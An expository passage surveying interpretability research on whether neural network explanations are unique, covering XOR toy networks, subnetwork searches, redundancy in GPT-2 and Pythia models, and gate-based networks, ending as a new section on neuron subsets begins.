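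To deal with such interactions, Fakhar and Hilgetag used the Shapley value, a game-theoretic measure of each member's contribution to a group's result. The experimenter removes the parts one after another in a random order, records how much performance changes when each part is removed, and averages that part's changes over many orders. Fakhar and Hilgetag also measured how two parts interact by subtracting what each contributes in the other's absence from their joint contribution.

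We can calculate these measures for the two branches, P and Q, by scoring performance as 1 if the output follows S and 0 if it is stuck at 0.

| Branches meet at | Loss from cutting P alone | Shapley value of P | Interaction of P and Q |
|---|---|---|---|
| OR | 0 | 1/2 | 1 − 1 − 1 = −1 |
| AND | 1 | 1/2 | 1 − 0 − 0 = 1 |

The Shapley value captures the contribution of the OR branches that single removals miss, but it is the same for both circuits. The interaction measure distinguishes them because it is negative for parts that can replace each other and positive for parts that depend on each other. Fakhar and Hilgetag say that Shapley values rank contributions but do not reveal what a part computes. They used the ranking to identify the "no action" unit, then worked out its role by following its activity during play.

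Wang and Kording (2022) returned to the simulated 6502 in *Learning domain-specific causal discovery from time series*. They disturbed individual transistors and recorded which others changed within half a clock cycle. The effects depended heavily on timing. Disturbing one transistor affected a large part of the chip at one moment but hardly anything at another. Disturbing a different transistor had no effect on the others at the moment tested, even though it was wired to them.

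Wang and Kording then trained a neural network to predict these influences from recordings of the undisturbed chip. They trained it on half of the transistors during Donkey Kong and tested it on the other half. Their main measure was average precision, which is high when a method ranks real influences above false ones. The network scored 0.48, while correlation and Granger causality each scored 0.13. It did about as well on Pitfall and Space Invaders, which were not in its training data, so it had learned something about the chip that was not specific to one game.

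This is a clear improvement, but it only recovers influences between pairs of transistors. An analyst would still have to work out which transistors form a register or an adder. The method also needs many training examples with known answers. Wang and Kording used a processor partly because neuroscience and medicine lack large sets of recordings in which researchers already know what influences what.

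## Counting the explanations of small networks that compute XOR

The 6502 has too many parts for anyone to check every possible account of how it works, but a neural network with a few units is small enough. Researchers can train one to compute XOR, list every explanation of a given form and count how many pass the usual tests. If several incompatible explanations pass, the explanation is called non-identifiable, a term from statistics.

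### Two hand-built networks

A threshold unit outputs 1 if its weighted inputs plus a constant exceed 0, and 0 otherwise. One such unit can't compute XOR. Suppose its weights are v and w and its constant is c. The unit outputs 0 for the inputs 00 only if c is not positive. It outputs 1 for 10 and 01 only if v + c and w + c are both positive, which makes their sum, v + w + 2c, positive too. Since c is not positive, v + w + c is at least as large as that sum. The unit therefore outputs 1 for 11, where XOR gives 0.

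Adding two hidden units between the inputs and the output unit solves the problem. The table gives the weights for two solutions.

| Network | Unit | First weight | Second weight | Constant |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OR–AND | A OR B | 1 (on A) | 1 (on B) | −0.5 |
| OR–AND | A AND B | 1 (on A) | 1 (on B) | −1.5 |
| OR–AND | Output | 1 (on OR) | −1 (on AND) | −0.5 |
| Two-case | A but not B | 1 (on A) | −1 (on B) | −0.5 |
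| Two-case | B but not A | −1 (on A) | 1 (on B) | −0.5 |
| Two-case | Output | 1 (on "A but not B") | 1 (on "B but not A") | −0.5 |

The OR–AND network works like the OR–NAND circuit, and the two-case network works like the two-case circuit. The networks' hidden units respond to the four inputs as follows.

| A | B | OR, AND | A but not B, B but not A | Output of both networks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
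| 0 | 0 | 0, 0 | 0, 0 | 0 |
| 0 | 1 | 1, 0 | 0, 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 0 | 1, 0 | 1, 0 | 1 |
| 1 | 1 | 1, 1 | 0, 0 | 0 |

In the OR–AND network, 01 and 10 produce identical hidden activations, so nothing after the hidden layer can depend on which input was 1. In the two-case network, 00 and 11 produce identical activations instead. A neuroscientist who recorded only the hidden units would therefore group the inputs differently for each network.

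### Trivial changes to the weights

Many networks with different weights differ only trivially. Swapping two hidden units along with their connections doesn't change how the network works. If the units use ReLU, doubling a unit's incoming weights and constant doubles its activation, and halving its outgoing weights cancels the effect. *Sharp Covering-Number Bounds for Feedforward ReLU Networks via Parameter Symmetries* (2026) analyses both changes for whole layers. If the units use tanh, reversing the sign of a unit's input reverses the sign of its output, so flipping the signs of its constant and all its incoming and outgoing weights also makes no difference. A layer of three tanh units can be reordered in 6 ways and sign-flipped in 8, so 48 sets of weights describe the same network.

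None of these changes can turn the OR–AND network into the two-case network. Reordering doesn't change a hidden unit's incoming weights, and rescaling and sign-flipping multiply them all by the same number, so the ratio of the unit's weight on A to its weight on B stays the same. That ratio is 1 for both hidden units of the OR–AND network and −1 for both hidden units of the two-case network.

Training can produce real differences of this kind. Theiss, Saxe and colleagues (2026), in *Parameter Symmetries Determine Representational Geometry in Overparameterized Nonlinear Networks*, trained networks with two ReLU units on XOR from random starting weights and obtained six distinct solutions, which fell into two families. Solutions from different families agree on the four XOR inputs but compute different functions between them. The ReLU versions of the hand-built networks show how this can happen.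 The OR–AND version is ReLU(a + b) − 2 ReLU(a + b − 1), as described earlier, and the two-case version is ReLU(a − b) + ReLU(b − a). When a and b are both 0.5, the first outputs 1 and the second outputs 0.

Theiss and colleagues also compared which inputs produced similar hidden activity, a standard method in neuroscience. The patterns from opposite families were nearly uncorrelated, so the method seemed to separate them. But the researchers could easily undo this separation by adding a spare unit whose outgoing weight was 0, duplicating it and scaling up the copies. This left the network's output unchanged but made its overall pattern of activity resemble that of the opposite family.

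Spare units can also supply parts of the same signal. In one set of 20 training runs on XOR with three hidden units, about 70% of the networks contained a complete XOR network with only two hidden units, so the third could be removed. In at least one of the others, two hidden units computed the same function and each supplied half of the signal that the output unit needed. Removing either one caused errors, but doubling the outgoing weight of the remaining one corrected them. Ablating one unit at a time would therefore have made both look essential, as with the two branches that meet at an AND gate.

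### Two ways to search for an explanation

In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* (2025), Méloux, Maniu and colleagues asked whether only one explanation of a network's behaviour meets the standard criteria of mechanistic interpretability. They trained small networks on Boolean functions, mainly XOR, and listed every candidate explanation. An explanation consists of an algorithm, here a set of logic gates, and the place in the network where each step happens. Researchers can look for either one first.

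The subnetwork-first strategy is to find a subnetwork that reproduces the whole network's answers and then interpret it. Interpreting it means deciding which activations of each unit count as 0 and which as 1, and naming the resulting gates. The interpretation must be consistent, meaning that the named gates give the same results as the units.

The ReLU version of the OR–AND network shows how this requirement works. Its first unit has an activation of 0 for the inputs 00, 1 for 01 and 10, and 2 for 11. The unit is an OR gate if 1 and 2 both count as "on", and an AND gate if only 2 does. The AND reading is inconsistent because the second unit is also an AND gate, and no gate that receives A AND B twice can output XOR. The second unit can still be called NAND if its labels are reversed, which makes the output OR AND NAND. Since each unit's labels can be reversed independently, there are four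 consistent interpretations, which differ only in what they call 0 and 1.

In the algorithm-first strategy, researchers start with a candidate algorithm and search for units that carry its intermediate values. They test each proposed location with interchange interventions. Suppose the algorithm computes A OR B and A AND B, then outputs 1 if the OR value is 1 and the AND value is 0. Researchers hypothesise that the first hidden unit of the threshold OR–AND network carries the OR value. They run the network on 00 but give that unit its activation from 01, which is 1. If the hypothesis is right, the output should change to 1, and it does. Had they tested the second unit instead, the same swap would have left the output at 0. A location scores perfectly if the network's output matches the one expected from the algorithm after every such swap.

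This test can distinguish the two hand-built designs. The two-case algorithm needs a value for "A but not B". The OR–AND network has the same hidden activations for 01 and 10, so no hidden unit or group of units can carry that value. The tests were much less decisive for trained networks, which usually have more units than they need.

### What the counts include

For one small XOR network, Méloux and colleagues found 85 subnetworks that reproduced its answers perfectly. Each had an average of 535.8 interpretations, for a total of about 45,500 combinations of a subnetwork and an interpretation. Using the algorithm-first strategy, they found 159 perfect mappings between the network and two candidate algorithms.

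| Count | What counts as a separate item | What the count leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| 85 subnetworks | Any different selection of parts, even if two selections differ by one connection | What the parts compute |
| 535.8 interpretations per subnetwork | Any different consistent assignment of gates | Accounts that don't use logic gates |
| 159 mappings | Any different location for an algorithm's intermediate values | Algorithms that nobody proposed |

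The 45,500 explanations should not all be counted as rival theories of how the network computes XOR. Two subnetworks that share nearly all their connections may explain the computation in much the same way, and some interpretations may differ as little as the four readings of the OR–AND network do. A subnetwork can also easily pass the test by accident, since XOR has only four input combinations. But Méloux and colleagues report incompatible explanations at every stage, including under the stricter interchange test, and two are enough to show that the criteria don't guarantee a unique answer.

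As the hidden layers widened from two units to five, the median number of explanations rose from 38 to 910,000 for the subnetwork-first strategy and from 8 to 3,700 for the algorithm-first strategy. Part of the increase comes from having more candidates to try. In a network with two hidden layers and one output, this widening raises the number of connections from 10 to 40 and the number of possible subsets of connections from 1,024 to about 1.1 trillion. The share of candidates that pass may therefore be falling even as the number that pass rises, but an analyst still has to choose among those that pass.

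Longer training and added noise did not remove the problem. Neither did training a network on several gates at once, which might be expected to leave less room for alternatives because each unit has more to do. Méloux and colleagues also examined a larger network that classified images of handwritten digits, and found 3,209 subnetworks that passed, not counting their interpretations. This figure is best treated as a minimum, since even 100 connections have about 10³⁰ subsets and no search could cover every subset in an ordinary digit classifier.

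*Characterizing Mechanistic Uniqueness and Identifiability Through Circuit Analysis* followed up by varying how small networks were built and trained. Wider hidden layers again produced many more equivalent subnetworks. Methods that push a network towards using fewer connections were only weakly associated with uniqueness, although they are the obvious remedy. Task complexity was a strong predictor. On simpler tasks, networks collapsed to a single causal pathway, but more and more redundant subnetworks contained it, so a large count can coexist with a single route from input to output. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (2026) reports that non-identifiability persists in language models with up to 1.4 billion parameters.

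### Trying to pick one subnetwork

In 2026 a series of posts called "Which Circuit is it?" tried to find the best of the perfect subnetworks in a tiny XOR network with two hidden layers of two tanh units each. Several subnetworks were perfect, meaning they gave the right answer for all four inputs, and many of these were not contained in one another. Looking for the fewest connections didn't identify a single best subnetwork, because some had equally few connections in different arrangements.

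The series first compared subnetworks by observation alone, using more inputs and the network's exact output instead of just 0 or 1. Two candidates, numbered 34 and 44, performed similarly. When the experimenters added noise to the inputs, 44 seemed to match the full network's exact output better near 00, but 34 agreed with its final answers more often. Inputs far outside the normal range, such as 0 and 10, did not separate them either. The experimenters then repeated the tests on a network trained without noise. The subnetworks now differed more, but the tests ranked them differently. Candidate 44 did better with noise, and another candidate, 47, did better on the distant inputs. Some subnetworks computed XOR more reliably than the full network, but this does not make them better explanations of it, since an explanation of a network should reproduce its mistakes too.

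The experimenters next intervened on single units. If a subnetwork explains the full network, changing a unit that belongs to both should affect both in the same way, and changing a unit outside the subnetwork should have little effect. For changes within the normal range of activations, subnetwork 34 matched the full network slightly better than subnetwork 44. Extreme changes inside the subnetwork did little to distinguish the candidates, probably because tanh flattens out at large values and makes most subnetworks look alike. Extreme changes outside it disrupted the output whichever subnetwork the experimenters had chosen. Averaged over the four kinds of change, subnetwork 34 did better, but the difference was too small to settle the question.

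The fourth post, *Comparing Across Possible Worlds*, treated each subnetwork as a single part and the rest of the network as its surroundings. It ran the network on the input of interest (the clean run) and on a different input (the corrupted run), and transplanted activations between the two runs.

| Score | What the experimenter does | What a good subnetwork should show | Did it separate the candidates? |
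|---|---|---|---|
| Sufficiency | Puts the subnetwork's clean activations into the corrupted run | The clean answer returns | No |
| Necessity | Puts the subnetwork's corrupted activations into the clean run | The clean answer disappears | No |
| Completeness | Puts the surroundings' clean activations into the corrupted run | The clean answer does not return | Yes |
| Independence | Puts the surroundings' corrupted activations into the clean run | The clean answer remains | Yes |

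Subnetwork 34 scored highest on both completeness and independence. Only these tests, which interfered with everything outside the explanation, separated the candidates. Analysts may neglect the rest of the network if they concentrate on the parts they have found.

This settled which units to include but not which connections, because the experimenters had compared only the fullest version of each subnetwork. When they removed different connections from subnetwork 34, the top-scoring versions tied, and some were not contained in others. *Comparing Across Possible Worlds* suggests that methods based on activations may have reached their limit here, and that the next step is to analyse the weights directly.

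The series studied very few networks, and others could reasonably choose not to average the scores from different interventions. A more serious problem is that the experimenters knew the right truth table but not the right subnetwork. They could show that 34 did best on their tests, but they had no independent answer to check the tests against. A hand-built network with known OR and AND units and some spare parts would provide one.

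### Whether an explanation has to be unique

Méloux and colleagues suggest three responses to their results: expect less of explanations, strengthen the criteria, or accept that several explanations may be valid.

The case for expecting less is that people often want an explanation so they can predict or control a network, and several explanations may serve equally well. *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (2026) connects this attitude with constructive empiricism, the view that a theory needs to fit what people can observe but need not describe hidden reality. Its example is a sparse autoencoder, a tool that breaks a network's activations into simpler features. Researchers can use these features to predict and steer a model without claiming that they are the model's real concepts.

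Judging explanations by their usefulness still rules some out. Suppose an engineer wants to turn the threshold OR–AND network into one that computes OR. An engineer with the correct explanation silences the AND unit and succeeds. One who believed that the network used the two-case method would expect the same edit to leave only half of XOR, an output of 1 for one of the two unequal inputs. Both explanations predict the four original outputs, but only the correct one predicts the result of the edit. A pragmatist therefore has a reason to reject explanations that fail under intervention. The pragmatist can accept all the remaining ones as long as they predict the same result for every change that anyone wants to make, which may be true of the tied versions of subnetwork 34.

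Méloux and colleagues accept that prediction and control may not require uniqueness, but think that non-identifiability is a problem if interpretability is supposed to provide understanding. It also matters when people use an explanation as evidence. *Explanation Multiplicity* (2026) takes non-identifiability as its premise and measures the problems it causes when someone files an explanation instead of just publishing it. An auditor who received one of the 85 subnetworks, and was assured that it reproduced the network perfectly, would not know that 84 others did too.

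Stricter criteria can require more reliable agreement, smaller subnetworks, or both. Hadad, Katz and Bassan (2026) pursue both in *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability*. To check agreement, they join a network to a copy of the subnetwork and use a verification program to prove that the outputs stay close over a continuous range of inputs, much as engineers compare two digital circuits with a miter. On image classifiers, this method gave guarantees that sampling couldn't. Subnetworks that researchers had found by sampling stopped agreeing with the full network after tiny changes to the input.

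Size is harder to use as a criterion, because "smallest" has several meanings. Hadad and colleagues illustrate them with a toy network that takes the XOR of six parts:

- part 1 outputs B
- parts 2 and 3 each output A
- parts 4 and 5 each output A XOR B
- part 6 always outputs 0

The two copies of A cancel out, as do the two copies of A XOR B, so the whole network outputs B. An analyst who removes one part at a time can delete part 6 but must then stop, because removing any other single part changes the output. That leaves five parts, although part 1 is enough by itself. Parts 1, 2 and 3 together also pass the test that no single part is removable, but removing 2 and 3 as a pair leaves the output unchanged. A stricter test requires that no group of parts is removable. Five subnetworks pass it: part 1 by itself, and the four pairs that combine part 2 or 3 with part 4 or 5, which work because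 A XOR (A XOR B) is B. Only the strictest criterion, having the fewest parts, selects part 1 alone.

Even this answer is a questionable account of what the network does. In the full network, parts 2 to 5 are all active, and removing any one of them changes the output. Part 1 is the shortest way to get the right answer, but someone predicting the effects of damage would need to know about the other four. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) also notes that scientists often use simplicity and similar virtues to decide between hypotheses that fit the data, but that these don't always single out one explanation. For example, simplicity gives no reason to prefer one of the XOR subnetworks with equally few connections over another.

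Theiss and colleagues prove a more hopeful result about the patterns of activity inside a network. Under certain conditions, the patterns are unique if one considers only the versions of a network with the smallest overall weights. These versions don't include large spare units that contribute nothing, so each feature's prominence reflects how much the output depends on it. But the result applies only to networks that have been through some selection for small weights, and an analyst can't assume that every trained network has.

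The remaining response is to accept several explanations. *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* treats the problem as one of underdetermination, in which incompatible theories fit all the available evidence and only further assumptions can decide between them. *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy* questions whether a network has one true decomposition and recommends explanatory pluralism, the use of different models for different purposes. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* describes the opposing realist view, in which a network implements a particular algorithm and a theory of causal abstraction defines what counts as implementing it.

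Pluralism is convincing when the explanations are compatible. Descriptions of an adder in gates and in transistors can both be true, as can explanations that describe parallel routes carrying the same signal. Pluralism is much less convincing when explanations make conflicting claims about the same units. Under one labelling, the first hidden unit of the OR–AND network can't compute both OR and "A but not B", and an intervention can show which claim is false. The large counts from XOR networks include both compatible and conflicting explanations, so they can't settle the dispute between realists and pluralists. An analyst would first have to sort the surviving explanations into relabellings, parallel routes and real conflicts.

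### Reading logic from the weights

In *Towards Combinatorial Interpretability of Neural Computation*, Adler, Alistarh and Shavit (2025) look for explanations in the weights instead of the activations. They mostly ignore the exact size of each weight and look at whether it is positive, negative or close to zero. They start from the ReLU unit for AND, ReLU(x + y − 1). A network can use several such units for the same pair of inputs, and if two inputs have positive weights to the same group of units, the network probably combines them there.

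In Adler and colleagues' main example, a network with 16 inputs and 16 hidden units learned a formula that uses OR to join eight pairs of inputs, such as (x3 AND x11) and (x9 AND x13). The raw weights looked meaningless. But when Adler and colleagues placed paired inputs side by side and kept only the hidden units with positive outgoing weights, the two columns of weights for each pair were almost identical. Inputs 3 and 11, for example, both had positive weights to the same six units.

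Most units served several pairs. Unit 4 responded to four of them, so it also became active when x3 and x4, which belong to different pairs, were both 1. Two things kept this from producing a false match. Inputs 3 and 4 shared only two of these units, while inputs 3 and 11 shared six, so the signal from 3 and 4 was weaker. Units with negative outgoing weights responded when only one input in a pair was 1, which is roughly XOR, and this counted against a match.

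To recover the formula from the weights, a simple program found, for each input, the other input whose weights were most similar, ignoring sign, and predicted that the two were a pair. When the network had enough training data to learn the task well, the program almost always reconstructed the entire formula. This is stronger than finding a subnetwork that gives the right outputs, because it recovers the rule that produced the training data. However, the program relies on the assumption that the formula consists of pairs. Without that assumption, an analyst would have to know what kind of pattern to look for, as Subramanyan and colleagues did when they searched chips for adders.

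The approach has been tried mainly on Boolean formulas and networks with a single hidden layer, and Adler and colleagues describe their work on more complex networks as preliminary. It led to an explanation of when training fails. With four-variable clauses, errors began to appear when the number of clauses reached the number of hidden units, apparently because the network could no longer fit in enough groups of units without too much overlap.

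### Networks made of gates

Another option is to build the network from logic gates from the start. Training usually works by small adjustments, but an AND gate can't be changed slightly towards OR. *Fully Trainable Deep Differentiable Logic Gate Networks and Lookup Table Networks* (2026) describes the usual solution. During training, each unit is a weighted mixture of all 16 two-input functions, extended to accept values between 0 and 1. Training adjusts the weights, and afterwards each unit keeps only the function with the largest weight. Counters then add up the outputs of groups of gates.

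In *Certifiable Boolean Reasoning Is Universal*, Li, Kratsios and colleagues (2026) train a network that also chooses which two signals each gate receives. Whatever its settings, every sample from it is a valid Boolean circuit. It reproduced the complete truth table for 97.1% of the test formulas, compared with 98.7% to 99.9% for ordinary ReLU networks of various matched sizes. Every unit in the gate network had only two possible values, but in the ordinary networks only about 10% of the units in the first hidden layer and 20% of hidden units overall did.

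Li and colleagues think this casts doubt on whether ordinary networks reason by logic. The ReLU version of the OR–AND network is a reason to be cautious about that conclusion. Its first unit fails their test because it takes the values 0, 1 and 2, so it can't be a Boolean gate unless some of those values are grouped together. Yet the network computes XOR exactly, and its method takes one sentence to explain.

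A third method learns the gates first and then makes the neural network from them. The program in *Certifiably Interpretable Training of ReLU-MLPs for Boolean Tasks with Guaranteed Truth-Table Generalization* (2026) builds a circuit of AND, OR and XOR gates from examples. In each round, it finds the inputs that most influence the remaining errors, computes a small correction and joins it to the existing circuit with XOR. Finally, it replaces each gate with a small group of ReLU units that computes the same function. Because the location of every gate is known in advance, networks like this could provide the correct answers that tests such as those in the "Which Circuit is it?" series lack.

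Readable gates show each unit's truth table and which activations count as 0 and 1, but not the unit's role in the network. An XOR gate in a trained gate network could have any of the roles that XOR gates have in designed circuits, and its label would be the same in each. In the program that learns by correction, some XOR gates apply a correction to an earlier answer. This is obvious to anyone who knows the procedure, but someone who had only the finished network would have to work it out from the circuit around the gate.

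Researchers often have to simplify the gates before they can read them. *Learning Interpretable Differentiable Logic Networks for Time-Series Classification* (2025) extracts the rules that a gate network has learned and shortens them with algebra software. The shorter formula is easier to understand and has the same truth table, but it need not match the network's wiring. If the software turned the two-case formula into (A OR B) AND (A NAND B), a reader would learn that the network computes XOR but might wrongly conclude that it contains an OR gate.

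Gate labels can also be more specific than the network's function requires, like the OR symbol at the end of a full adder's carry path. If a gate never receives two 1s during training, the choice between OR and XOR may depend only on its random starting weights. An analyst can detect such labels by searching the gate network for don't-cares, as chip designers do.

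## Alternative subnetworks in language models

A language task can involve thousands of prompts, whereas XOR has only four inputs. The extra prompts should rule out more candidate subnetworks, but a language model also has far more connections to choose from. Five studies from 2025 and 2026 looked at whether searching one trained language model leads to a single subnetwork. In all five, different searches or choices of parts gave different results, but the researchers disagree about why.

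In these studies, a connection usually runs from one component, such as an attention head, to a later component that takes its output as input. The overlap of two subnetworks is the number of connections they share, divided by the number that appear in at least one of them.

### Two subnetworks for one task

*All Circuits Lead to Rome* (Chen, Jin and colleagues, 2026) mainly studies GPT-2 small, an early language model with 12 layers of 12 attention heads. In the main task, the model reads that Brian and Justin had an argument and that Brian spoke to someone afterwards. It should continue with "Justin", the name that has appeared only once.

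The search program used by Chen, Jin and colleagues gives each of the model's roughly 32,500 connections an adjustable score. It tunes the scores so that the few connections it keeps can do the task alone and the rest of the model can't. After finding one subnetwork, they ran the search again with a penalty for reusing its connections. To test a subnetwork, they set the value carried by every connection outside it to 0.

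The two searches produced subnetwork A, with 1,158 connections, and subnetwork B, with 1,289. Both ranked the right name above the wrong one on every prompt, but they shared only 96 connections, an overlap of 4.1%. Two random selections of the same sizes would share about 46. Without the penalty, two searches from different random starting points gave an overlap of 18.5%, so the search tends somewhat to find the same connections.

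The method also found pairs of subnetworks with little overlap for several grammar tasks and for a task about documenting Python code. Overlap was at most 11%, and every subnetwork was at least 91% accurate. Searches in a second model, Pythia-160M, gave similarly varied results, although its subnetworks for the name task were only about 80% accurate.

Chen, Jin and colleagues conclude that several mechanisms for the same task are active side by side in normal operation, but their own removal test makes this doubtful. When they removed A from the full model, accuracy fell to 46%, about the same as guessing between the two names, even though 1,193 of B's 1,289 connections were still in place. If B were an independent route to the answer, the model should have been able to use it, unless the 96 missing connections were essential or the rest of the damaged model interfered. By contrast, cutting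 one of two branches that meet at an OR gate does no harm. A and B can each do the task in isolation, but this doesn't mean either can replace the other inside the full model.

### Three connections that nearly suffice

Chen, Jin and colleagues then ran 20 searches with the penalty. The resulting subnetworks averaged 929 connections and 99.6% accuracy. Only 11 connections appeared in all 20 subnetworks, while 7,382 appeared in at least one, and Chen, Jin and colleagues see no sign of convergence on a common core. But 20 random selections of that size would almost certainly share no connections. The 11 shared connections were also over 90% accurate by themselves, which suggests that they are a core of some kind.

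Just three connections reached 86.7% accuracy. They form a chain from the input text to the first block of ordinary units, then to a late attention head, and then to the output. The chain gives the head content to pass on but no information about which words to attend to, so the head probably averages over the whole prompt. The wrong name appears twice in the prompt and the right name once, so a head that lowered the score of every name it read would usually favour the right one, because it would lower the repeated name's score more. If that is how the chain works, its accuracy is little evidence of how the full model recognises the right name.

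Removing any one of the three connections from the full model left accuracy at 99.8% or higher, but removing any two reduced it to about 31%. If the connections worked only as a simple chain, removing a second one would do no further damage, so they must also contribute through other routes.

It seems hard to find a subnetwork that does the name task without any of the three connections. When Chen, Jin and colleagues excluded all three from the search, it found no subnetwork with over 80% accuracy. The search succeeded only after they split the prompts into those where the first name is repeated and those where the second is. They take this as evidence that even the core is dispensable. However, the split makes the task easier. If the first name is always the repeated one, the answer is always the second name, and a subnetwork can find it without detecting any repetition.

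### What the existence theorem proves

Chen, Jin and colleagues also give a theorem about when a model has two faithful subnetworks with little overlap. It rests on three simplifying assumptions. The first is that components' outputs add up without the normalisation that real transformers apply. The second is that each connection contributes a nearly fixed amount to the final scores on a given prompt, whichever other connections are present. The third is that the full model's highest-scoring answer always scores at least some margin γ above the second-highest.

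The proof has four steps:

1. List a connection's contributions to every score on every prompt, which gives D numbers. Adding the lists for a subnetwork's connections gives the subnetwork's total effect.
2. Divide the space of possible totals into cells of width δ. If there are more subnetworks of a given size than cells, two of them must fall into the same cell, so their totals differ by at most δ in every score.
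3. Count the subnetworks that overlap heavily with any given one. If some cell contains more subnetworks than that, it must contain two with little overlap.
4. If a subnetwork's scores all stay within less than γ/2 of the full model's, its preferred answer is the same, because the leader can't lose enough, or a rival gain enough, to close the gap.

The second and third steps show that two subnetworks match each other, but not that either matches the full model, which the fourth step depends on. Two subnetworks that contributed nothing to the choice of name would also match each other. The proof assumes closeness to the full model, and the theorem as stated also assumes that two sets of connections with little overlap and matching effects exist.

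The counting argument also stops guaranteeing a match once there are enough prompts. The proof uses a coarse description in which GPT-2 small has 13 removable connections per layer, or 156 in all, and therefore at most 2¹⁵⁶ subnetworks. Its formula gives at least 2ᴰ cells. If only the two names' scores matter, 78 prompts make D equal to 156, so there are at least as many cells as subnetworks. A finer description has more connections and so more subnetworks, but each extra prompt multiplies the number of cells. The theorem makes alternative subnetworks in large models less surprising, but the evidence that they exist comes from the experiments.

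### Different inputs, one mechanism

*Many Circuits, One Mechanism* describes similar variety but interprets it differently. The study tested five Pythia models, with 70 million to 1.4 billion parameters, on a copying task. The model sees five words, a target word, ten unrelated words and then the first five words again, and should produce the target. The researchers drew the words from four bands based on their frequency in the training data, and added a mixed condition as a control.

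The searches used ACDC, a program that removes connections one at a time and restores any whose loss changes the output by more than a set threshold. ACDC replaced each removed signal with the signal from a prompt without the repetition. Three searches for each of five conditions in each of five models produced 75 subnetworks.

In the four larger models, subnetworks found for one word-frequency band worked almost as well on the others, averaging 88% to 96% accuracy on their own band and 86% to 95% on the rest. Connections that appeared in at least three of the five conditions recovered at least 99% of a complete subnetwork's performance. The subnetworks' structure alone suggested that the models handled rare and common words differently, because subnetworks from the same band overlapped slightly more than subnetworks from different bands, and in the four larger models the ones for rare words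 were bigger.

Interchange interventions at the last word of the prompt gave the same result without relying on the subnetworks. In the four larger models, the output followed the transplanted activations at least 94% of the time, and the rate was almost the same whether or not the two prompts used words from the same band.

Such tests might be too weak to detect different mechanisms. To check this, the researchers trained small transformers to follow two rules, copying from the prompt or answering from a memorised table. The first symbol of the prompt signalled which rule to use. In six models, separate ablations confirmed that the rules depended on different parts, and connections specific to one rule did not help with the other. This shows that the method can detect different mechanisms, at least in small models trained to have them.

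However, the subnetworks for the copying task are not perfectly interchangeable. In the largest model, those from the two rarer bands scored 92.1% on common words, but those from the two more common bands scored 71.7% on rarer words. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* attributes this difference to size, because the subnetworks for rarer words contain most of the connections in the others. In a second task, on subject–verb agreement, the difference was reversed in four of the five models.

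Both studies conclude that researchers shouldn't treat one subnetwork as the mechanism for a task. Chen, Jin and colleagues think the alternative subnetworks are distinct, coexisting mechanisms. According to *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, the subnetworks are different selections of connections that carry out the same computation, and the evidence doesn't establish that a model contains several independent mechanisms.

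Some of this disagreement comes from the methods. Chen, Jin and colleagues penalised reuse and got overlaps of a few per cent, while the ACDC searches had no such penalty and gave average overlaps of 37% to 79%. Setting everything outside a subnetwork to 0 is also a harsher test than filling in signals from a similar prompt, because those signals still carry ordinary information about the text. An interchange intervention between A and B would help settle the question, since it could show whether they pass the same information by different routes or work it out in different ways.

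### Backup components and parallel routes

Some redundancy appears only after part of a model is removed. Chen, Jin and colleagues describe earlier work in which Wang and colleagues identified attention heads in GPT-2 small that copy the right name to the output. When the experimenters removed these heads, other heads that had been largely inactive took over. McGrath and colleagues later observed similar compensation after removing heads or whole layers and named it the hydra effect.

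Other routes operate in parallel. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* cites a study of Llama-2 7B in which several routes simultaneously wrote the answer to the output during step-by-step reasoning, each using a different part of the text. To distinguish a backup from a parallel route, an experimenter has to measure the second component before and after removing the first, because a backup becomes more active after the removal, while a parallel route was already contributing.

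### AND, OR and ADDER connections

Chen, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Circuit Completeness in Language Models*, sort the connections that feed a component into three arrangements. In an AND arrangement, the component needs all its incoming signals. In an OR arrangement, any one of them is enough. In an ADDER arrangement, each signal makes its own contribution to a total. (This "ADDER" is a sum of signals, not a circuit that adds binary numbers.)

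The arrangement determines which connections an experiment will find. Researchers usually compare a clean prompt with an altered one that calls for a different answer. In noising, they run the model on the clean prompt and insert signals from the altered one. In denoising, they run it on the altered prompt and restore clean signals. The table shows what happens when they change one of two connections.

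| Arrangement | Noise one connection | Denoise one connection |
|---|---|---|
| AND | The clean result is lost | No effect |
| OR | No effect | The clean result returns |
| ADDER | Part of the effect is lost | Part of the effect returns |

Noising finds complete AND arrangements but misses some or all of an OR arrangement, and denoising does the reverse. Most search methods use noising. A program such as ACDC, which removes connections one at a time, discards the first connection it tests in an OR pair because removing it does no harm. The second connection then becomes essential and is kept, so the order of the search alone determines which connection survives.

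Experiments by Chen, Jin and colleagues fit this explanation. The researchers changed only the order in which ACDC examined the attention heads within each layer. The resulting subnetworks had about 353 connections on average. Only 174 connections appeared in every run, while 608 appeared in at least one.

Chen, Yang and colleagues combined noising and denoising searches on GPT-2 small. They classed connections found only by noising as AND, those found only by denoising as OR, and those found by both as ADDER. They then removed one or two connections that fed the same component. For AND connections, removing one did about as much damage as removing two. For OR connections, removing one did very little damage. For ADDER connections, removing two did much more damage than removing one.

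In the name task, OR connections into a component came almost entirely from parts that earlier research had assigned the same role, while AND connections usually came from parts with different roles. This is good evidence that some of the redundancy is in the model itself.

The combined method also made searches more consistent. With one program, 1,000-connection subnetworks for the name task differed between runs by about 90 fewer connections on average than with noising alone. This improvement doesn't show that OR arrangements cause most of the variation.

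The labels have three weaknesses. If one search keeps many more connections than the other, some ADDER connections are mislabelled AND or OR. The labels also depend on which prompt the experimenter calls clean. Swapping the clean and altered prompts swaps AND and OR, just as swapping 0 and 1 does for a logic gate. Finally, the scheme has no label for XOR. Changing either input of an XOR gate changes its output, so both searches would find both connections and they would be labelled ADDER, even though changing both inputs together leaves the output unchanged.

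### Every subset of 12 neurons

A group of neurons, the individual units in a model's layers, can be small enough to test completely. *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?* (Yavuz, 2026) starts from a demonstration by the AI company Goodfire. Removing 18 neurons from the model Qwen3-32B changed its answer to a riddle about *The Lion King* from "Scar" to "Simba", while removing 18 random neurons did not. Yavuz asked how much of such a group is necessary, and whether other neurons could have the same effect.

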